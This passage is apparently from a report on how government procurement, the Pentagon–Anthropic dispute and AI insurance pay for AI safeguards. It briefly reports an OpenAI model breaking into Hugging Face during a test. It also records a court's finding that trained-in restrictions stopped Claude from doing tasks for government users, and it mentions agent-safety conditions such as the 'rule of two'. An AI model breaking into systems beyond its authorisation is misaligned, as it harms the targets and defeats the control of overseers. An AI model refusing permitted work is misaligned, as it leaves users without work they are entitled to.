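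The agency may also be unable to get the evidence. Vought notes that agencies often buy AI through resellers and software integrators, so what they can learn depends on whether the original developer cooperates. The bank in the opening example has the same problem with its vendor. Agencies that use a free open-source model do not have to apply the memo's requirements, although they should check the model themselves.

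FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers the security of cloud services. An independent assessor tests controls such as encryption, access and logging, and agencies can reuse the result. Claude was cleared in June 2025 for FedRAMP High, the top level for unclassified information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic separately went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. Vendors must do real security work to pass these checks, but FedRAMP does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

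The GSA's proposed clause, by contrast, would have limited vendors' safeguards against misuse. It would have required vendors to allow any lawful government use, extending to civilian agencies the term that the Pentagon was demanding from Anthropic. Such a clause binds a vendor only once it is in the vendor's contract.

### What a one-dollar chatbot can fund

In August 2025, the GSA announced agreements that let federal agencies buy a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later offered Grok for 42 cents.

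At these prices, an agency's payment doesn't fund any assurance. In the bank example, the vendor spent $24,000 in staff time answering one customer's questions and fixing problems. If an agency asked for as much, the developer would spend $24,000 to earn a dollar, and it would lose only that dollar if the agency withheld payment under M-26-04.

The developer therefore has to pay for federal assurance with other customers' fees or investors' money. It might do so because it expects agencies to renew at a much higher price, or because a security authorisation helps it sell to banks. Either reason could justify the cost during a boom. A developer short of cash would find it harder to keep funding work for customers who might never pay full price. However, its existing documents and authorisations would cost less to maintain than they did to obtain.

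The Pentagon pays more. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. This could pay for a substantial safeguard team, but the agreement covers AI services of every kind and did not guarantee Anthropic the full amount.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

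American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used versions called Claude Gov, which already had looser safeguards than the commercial version. On the commercial version, Anthropic can detect some harmful activity as it happens and intervene. Claude Gov records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them, and the monitoring cannot block anything.

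The Pentagon's use policy was looser too. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system might choose and strike a target without a person deciding to. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

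In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

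Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that a promise to act lawfully would therefore not prevent them. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

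The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the military should decide how to use a lawful weapon or intelligence tool, and that a supplier should not be able to veto their decision. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that call in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

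Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

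Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### The designation

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and said it was trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

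A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose technology could be used to spy on or sabotage its systems. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, relying on two laws. In his supporting memo, Michael described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors and said Anthropic could disable it during a war. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

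Civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's order. The GSA withdrew Claude from its shared AI service, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over its limits, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. A developer could therefore meet all of its customers' technical requirements and still lose their business for an unrelated reason.

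### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the designation was made under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. The district court in San Francisco blocked the government's actions in late March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law and upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

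| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
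| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws, since an American company fits the word "person" much more easily than the word "adversary". The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Rita Lin, in the district court, pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave it security clearances and praise. The Pentagon mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and now argued that the company might sabotage a future version.

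In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that Claude might not perform as needed. He wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the court's best evidence that the Pentagon was not retaliating. Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon signed a contract with it, tried to expand the relationship, and acted only when negotiations failed.

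Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a serious problem that much alignment research tries to reduce. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with an equally opaque model with fewer contractual limits, it will end a disagreement with its supplier, but its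 AI will be no more predictable.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Going into December, Anthropic had won in San Francisco, but the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

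Neither court said that the Pentagon had to buy Claude, and even Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor. Whatever the full court decides, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from developers that won't allow "all lawful uses."

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

The argument that a vendor should not set policy is strongest when the government has no other supplier. If every leading developer had refused to allow mass surveillance, private companies would in effect have prohibited something that Congress had not. But Hegseth himself said there were many other suppliers, so the argument applies only weakly here. Anthropic refused to supply its model for two uses, and the Pentagon could buy a different one.

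But replacing Claude took time. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic's models. So for about seven months, the military depended partly on a supplier it said it could not trust. A government worried about vetoes has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, as the FSB suggests for banks.

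The two limits were also weak safeguards because they depended on the customer's honesty and on officials' reluctance to break a contract. But a written prohibition can help an employee object to an order or help a court decide a later dispute. The Pentagon cared enough about the wording to give up a supplier it had praised, which suggests it expected the limits to matter.

### What other developers accepted

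OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement permits use for all lawful purposes but refers to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI keeps control of its safety filters. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

In an internal memo that was later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the business Anthropic lost, so his assessment is hardly neutral. OpenAI's filters could prevent some misuse that Anthropic's unenforceable contract terms would not. The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that the government can remove limits based on current law and policy by changing that law or policy. Anthropic had raised this problem about surveillance.

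A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and technology trade associations also filed a brief on its side. OpenAI and Google were still willing to supply the Pentagon. When one developer refuses a customer's demand and its rivals do not, the customer can get what it wants by switching.

### What happened to Anthropic's other sales

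The direct contract with the Pentagon was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told the district court that if the designation and the related restrictions took full effect, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the reduction in its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the potential loss was at least twenty times the $100 million a year that the contract could have brought in. Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

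Some customers left Anthropic or prepared to. A partner whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began assessing their reliance on Claude, and more than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the government's actions would affect them. Many of these companies had no say in the dispute and didn't object to the safeguards.

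The government's lawyers later told the court in San Francisco that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. This narrower position and the March injunction probably prevented much of the damage.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the dispute, and federal interest in its products continued. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it by April. These facts suggest that a developer with strong products can survive a dispute with its largest potential customer. They do not show how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute,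 and a weaker company in a worse year might not have survived.

The episode reverses the simple model of the commercial floor, because the two limits cost Anthropic almost nothing to maintain but keeping them put billions of dollars of sales at risk. At a 50% margin, $2 billion of lost sales would cost $1 billion in profit. A developer that cared only about profit would have refused to drop the limits only if it expected a very large benefit elsewhere, perhaps in its reputation with other customers or staff. Anthropic's stated values are a more natural explanation for the refusal.

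### The White House accord

The same administration has also asked developers for more safety work. On September 29, 2026, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

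Developers would pay for these teams and auditors themselves, so the accord could put money directly into safety work inside frontier developers. The assurance budgets of banks and hospitals hardly do this. An internal safety team might also examine the risks from a company's use of its own models, which ordinary customers never see.

How much it adds depends on details that were not settled when the companies agreed. Several already had safety teams, and a company could meet the first deadline by renaming its existing team. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may at first have to audit companies against unfinished rules. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay would face the same pressure to be lenient as ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

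No law makes the commitments binding. After Anthropic's experience, a company's managers might worry about missing a deadline and disappointing the government, a powerful customer. But that fear is an uncertain way to enforce safety standards if the government also punishes suppliers for keeping limits it dislikes. Congress could make the standards binding by writing them into law, with penalties and a right to challenge them.

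### How European purchasing terms differ

Public bodies in the European Union can use model contract clauses for buying AI, which a European Commission-backed group updated in 2025. For high-risk AI, the clauses require the supplier to provide risk management, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity, in line with the duties in the AI Act. The clauses are voluntary, but even if a city leaves them out of a contract, the supplier must still meet its legal duties once those apply.

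American agencies rely much more on executive instructions. European legislators can change their minds too, but they had to amend a law to postpone the high-risk duties in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the fight over Claude could not have taken the same shape in Europe. The AI Act would not be the reason, since it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

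### Whether federal demand would last

Federal purchasing conditions can change quickly even when money is plentiful. The two OMB memos of April 2025 replaced the previous administration's memos on AI, as the Department of Energy (2026) notes in its purchasing guidance. If M-26-04 has expired by 2028, a developer that hired staff to test for political bias because of the memo might find that no agency is asking for the results. The next administration could require misuse testing instead, or no testing at all.

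The government's ability to pay is steadier than that of private customers. An AI slump would not directly reduce the Pentagon's budget, and the military would still need software. Suppose a developer earns 90 from private customers and 10 from the government. If private sales halve and government spending stays the same, the government's share of revenue rises from 10% to about 18%. The developer would then find it harder to refuse the government's terms, whether they required an outside audit or the removal of a limit on surveillance.

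## AI insurance: exclusions, specialist policies and underwriters' conditions

An insurer pays when a safeguard fails, so it has a stronger reason than a certification body to find out whether the safeguard works. It can inspect a customer's AI system before covering it, refuse cover until the customer fixes a weakness, and charge less for a safer system. Rune Kvist of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) compared this to the better rates drivers get for cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to Fortune (2025).

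Many insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and policies that explicitly cover AI losses are still few and small.

### How an insurer could pay for a safeguard

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price cover for AI agents. The insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the average cost of a failure multiplied by how often the agent fails and how much the customer uses it. The insurer then adjusts for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers will suffer the same failure at once, and adds a profit margin.

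Insurers usually use past claims to estimate how often losses occur. AI agents change too quickly for old claims to be a reliable guide, so Trout and colleagues would also rely on tests. Performance evaluations give the agent ordinary tasks to estimate how often it fails. Red teaming shows how much damage an attacker could make the agent cause.

Suppose the vendor of the bank's refund agent wants to insure against the agent's mistakes. The agent handles 2 million conversations a year, and tests suggest that one in 10,000 leads to a mistake costing $500, so expected losses are $100,000 a year. If the insurer's adjustments and profit margin double that, the annual premium is $200,000. A safeguard that halves the number of mistakes would cut the premium to $100,000, so the vendor would save money if the safeguard cost less than $100,000 a year.

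If the insurer never tests the agent, however, it charges $200,000 with or without the safeguard and also pays for the mistakes. The vendor then saves nothing directly by buying the safeguard, whereas without insurance the safeguard would have cut its losses by $50,000. Insurers call this problem moral hazard, and it means that insurance whose price doesn't depend on safeguards can be worse for safety than no insurance.

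Discounts in other fields have been smaller than the one in this example. Trout and colleagues report that American anaesthetists earned discounts of 15% to 25% by adopting safer practices, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. On a $200,000 premium, those discounts would be worth between $30,000 and $80,000. That would cover the $25,000 outside assessment assumed in the bank example but would not pay for many engineers.

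Underwriters can also set conditions. Trout and colleagues mention the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three risky abilities: handling input from untrusted people, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, opens their accounts and moves money. An underwriter applying the rule strictly might refuse cover unless an employee approved each refund. This condition would make the agent safer, but the vendor could meet it without any change to the developer's model.

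### What the new exclusions remove

An exclusion is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the standards body ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives the following descriptions of them from Verisk, the office's parent company.

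| Form | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

These forms would make little difference to the vendor of the refund agent, because when the agent pays the wrong person, the loss is purely financial and the vendor would normally claim for it under professional liability or cyber insurance. But some insurers have written their own broader exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes one from W.R. Berkley that bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a policyholder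 could lose cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

None of these exclusions depends on the customer's safeguards, so a vendor with an excellent misuse filter loses the same cover as a vendor without one. Exclusions do give companies some reason to be careful by making them pay for their own mistakes, which restores the $50,000 saving in the worked example.

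More than 60 groups of insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and most of the filings are based on the three standard forms. CSIS cites a report in The Information that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

An insurer with an approved exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG filed for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be. It may not be clear how widely insurers use the forms until customers renew their policies. In December, *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described the standard forms as optional and said insurers were deciding how much AI risk to keep. The filings are therefore good evidence that insurers are worried, but weak evidence of how many businesses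 have lost cover.

CSIS also overstates how much is already excluded. It counts 112 combinations of AI loss and policy type in a table adapted from the insurance broker Aon, and reports that about 80% are "Excluded". But many of those combinations pair a loss with a policy that was never meant to cover it, such as patent infringement under employment insurance. A business that holds the right policy for a loss may still be covered.

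Exclusions for AI agents may come next. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting them. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Existing cyber policies may already fail to cover what a rogue agent does if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

### Cover that insurers have not priced

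A policy that neither includes nor excludes AI may still pay for AI losses, which insurers call silent cover. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues cited an estimate from Aon that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The figure can only be rough, because they also report that many insurers probably do not know how exposed they are.

Many of the authors could benefit from the finding. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells specialist AI insurance. Others work for Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali. The authors also include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which might sell more AI if their customers could insure it. Some people in the insurance industry dismissed the warnings as overblown and as a way to sell AI cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

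The estimate is still plausible because insurers collect so little information. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and concluded that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI". Nearly half of respondents thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

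An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer uses AI cannot reward the customer for filtering or monitoring it. Most of the market is therefore closer to the version of the worked example in which the insurer never tests the agent and the safeguard doesn't save the vendor any money.

### Why AI is hard to insure

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

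| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Random losses | Failures may be systematic, and insurers cannot easily tell |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | A single incident can bring large fines or damage to reputation |
| Loss frequency | Insurers have little data on how often AI fails |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify risks and how customers manage them |
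| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty may push prices beyond what small firms can afford |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to promise large payments |
| Public policy | Society may object to insurance for harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law on copyright and liability is still changing |

The Geneva Association (2026) identifies the maximum loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

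The average loss is hard to estimate because similar mistakes can have very different costs. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over false statements in its AI search summaries.

The maximum loss is a problem because insurers rely on most customers not having losses at the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market for AI models that businesses use in their own applications, so one defect could affect thousands of insured companies at once. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including outages and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This exclusion would protect insurers from a ruinous year, but it would remove much of their financial interest in how well frontier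 developers build their models.

Insurers would need good records to enforce such an exclusion. Before paying for a wrong refund, an insurer would have to find out whether the model had invented a duplicate charge or the vendor had misconfigured the agent. Insurers therefore have a reason to require the audit trails that banks also want.

Better testing could reduce the information asymmetry, but insurers need access to a model to test it. Anthropic has restricted access to its most capable models for cybersecurity. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated benchmarks left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

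### The specialist policies

A few companies sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses as covered. The policies differ in what has to go wrong before they pay.

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for the AI's performance, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse. If they agreed that a tool would misread no more than 2% of loan documents and it misread 5%, the policy would pay without anyone having to sue. Munich Re has itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures.

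Armilla AI arranges policies backed by two insurers in the Lloyd's market, Chaucer and Axis Capital. The policies cover poor performance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and breaches of regulation, up to $25 million per customer.

Testudo launched its policy in January 2026 in partnership with Gallagher Re and MIT. It covers medium-sized and large companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI, if the claim is made while the policy is in force. A company whose AI performed badly could not claim unless it was sued.

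AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per customer, but only to customers that hold an AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Munich Re's trigger is the most closely tied to whether the AI works. A policy triggered by a lawsuit doesn't cover harms that never reach a court. If a chatbot helps a fraudster, for instance, the victim may never find out and so never sue the company that ran it.

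Larger insurers have also added AI cover to existing products. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven types of policy in June 2026. AXA XL has offered an AI add-on to its cyber policies since 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Companies that use an outside service such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do, don't qualify.

### How closely insurers look

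Munich Re's evaluation of the mortgage tool is among the more demanding checks by insurers, while others ask customers questions. Beazley's underwriters, for example, require customers to answer structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests asking what stops an agent from reaching systems outside its job, and warns that companies with weak controls may face restricted cover or much higher premiums.

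A questionnaire is cheap, but Trout and colleagues point out that customers often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Tests give better evidence but cost more. A $25,000 assessment could make sense for a policy with a $200,000 premium, but it would exceed a $20,000 premium. Trout and colleagues accept that thorough manual inspection would be too burdensome for many customers, and hope that automated tests and data from model providers will make inspection cheaper. Until then, small vendors will probably face little more than a questionnaire. An insurer that insists on invasive tests may also lose customers to one that does not.

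Sellers advertise their coverage limits, but what customers pay is much harder to find out. American regulators already require insurers to report their cyber insurance separately. Trout and colleagues want regulators to require the same for AI insurance, including the number of policies in force and the premiums written. Without such figures, nobody can say how much money depends on underwriters' conditions. Most of any premium would go to claims, administration and profit. The money that supports safeguards is the discount a customer earns and whatever it spends to qualify for cover.

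### The AIUC-1 standard

The AIUC-1 standard is the clearest attempt so far to make insurance depend on tested safeguards. It contains more than 50 safeguards, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind it. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with one of AIUC's founders and an auditor, lists the standard's six areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks.

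Some of these areas would be familiar to a bank. Accountability, for example, covers formal approvals, plans for AI failures and checks on suppliers, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains. The societal area is more unusual because it calls for guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security, which mostly harm people other than the customer.

AIUC-1 is also more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. To reduce hallucinations, it prescribes technical measures such as citations that users can follow and filters that check an answer against its sources. A company must also reach set scores in outside tests to be certified. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for AIUC, contrast this with ISO/IEC 42001, which has no pass mark and does not mention hallucinations.

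A company chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. Testers then run thousands of simulated attacks, and auditors examine the company's controls. The certificate lasts a year, but the tests recur every three months, so a vendor that weakened its filter after the first audit would have a good chance of being caught. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly.

Schellman, which also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. BSI also offers the certificate (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Schellman audited the automation company UiPath, whose certificate was announced in March (TechIntelPro, *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security*, 2026). It also audited Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for accounting firms and announced its certificate in May (Fieldguide, 2026). Both companies sell agents to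 other businesses, so the certificate helps them win customers whether or not they buy insurance.

AIUC has a conflict of interest. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security company Mindgard, notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. An easier standard would let more companies get certified, giving AIUC more potential insurance customers. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued securities also paid for the ratings.

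In AIUC's defence, unlike the rating agencies, it would lose money if it certified bad agents and then had to pay for their failures. The strength of this defence depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Its insurance is linked to Lloyd's of London, a market in which many firms supply the capital, so other insurers may bear much of the cost. Mindgard also describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. If a certified company doesn't buy it, a failure would harm only AIUC's reputation. Published test results, including the number of companies that failed, would help outsiders judge whether the standard is strict.

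### What insurance buyers say they want

The Geneva Association commissioned a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their organisation's current insurance costs to get it.

Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. The respondents did not have to spend anything, and it is easy to want insurance before seeing its price, its exclusions and the tests it requires. The insurance industry also paid for the survey. For a company that now spends $1 million a year on insurance, 10% more would be $100,000, which a finance director might well reject.

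Other answers make the headline figures look even weaker. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI. Some may be right because of silent cover, but these firms have little reason to pay extra until an insurer tells them they aren't covered. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay at least 10% more, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large ones.

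Demand was also stronger among companies that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure. These companies may simply understand the risk better. But if insurers cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, they will attract too many careless ones, raise their prices and drive careful customers away. This problem, called adverse selection, gives insurers a good reason to test safeguards.

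The survey's headline questions were about wanting and paying for cover. The answers do not show whether companies would accept quarterly test attacks on their systems, or improve a filter, to get it.

### Why little of the pressure reaches frontier developers

Most of these policies cover companies that build products on AI models or use them at work. Under their contracts with frontier developers, these companies bear much of the cost of failures. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other providers offer comparable terms.

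In the bank example, an agent handling ten million messages a month earned the developer $720,000 a year. If a fault in the model caused $5 million of losses, the developer would owe its customer at most $720,000 under such terms. An insurer that paid the customer's claim could try to recover the money from the developer, but the same limit would normally apply.

Claims over intellectual property are an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against them, which suggests that developers will accept more liability when they need to reassure buyers. The limit also does not bind people outside the contract, and several families have sued developers directly over deaths. Such lawsuits may push developers to improve their safeguards, whether or not an insurer is involved.

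Frontier developers buy little insurance relative to the claims against them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. OpenAI's insurers may well have asked about its safeguards, but they could lose at most $300 million, however large the disaster.

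Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure its own risks. A developer that insures itself still gains by avoiding losses, but no outside underwriter checks its work unless the captive passes some of the risk to a reinsurer.

Insurers could put indirect pressure on developers by charging vendors less for using a safer model. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The results varied widely between models of similar capability, apparently because their safeguards differed. If using a safer model cut a vendor's premium by $50,000 a year, the model's developer could charge more for it. But an insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model from its coverage has much less reason to offer that discount.

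Two proposals would apply directly to AI developers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer that frontier developers would own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to inspect their safeguards. The inspections could extend to how developers use their models internally.

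### What would happen in a downturn

Insurers earn most of their income outside AI, so they could keep offering AI cover after AI companies' sales fell. Demand for it would be less steady. Business buyers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot show proof of insurance, so a vendor would have to keep its AI cover if its clients insisted on it. But a company that had bought cover by choice could let it lapse at the next renewal. It might then drop the quarterly tests too, unless its clients still wanted the certificate.

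A downturn that began with an AI disaster would hurt this source of funding more. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers might withdraw abruptly, as they did from terrorism risk after September 11, 2001. Many insurers already have approval for AI exclusions and could start using them as policies come up for renewal. The refund agent's vendor would then lose its cover and its premium discount, and the most its safeguard would be worth to it would fall from $100,000 a year to the $50,000 of losses the safeguard prevents.

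## Cyber insurance and whether it made firms more secure

AI insurance is too new to know whether underwriters' conditions make companies safer. The closest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches and dates from the late 1990s. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the market grow. The department expected insurers to require good security from companies in return for cover and lower premiums.

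### From security audits to questionnaires

Early cyber insurers knew little about how often attacks would happen. AIG priced a policy against attacks that knock a website offline by comparing the attacks to fires, a method one of its executives later called "a complete guess". But insurers often looked closely at their customers' security. According to Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security had passed an outside audit. The broker InsureTrust sent auditors to test clients' networks and told the clients how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

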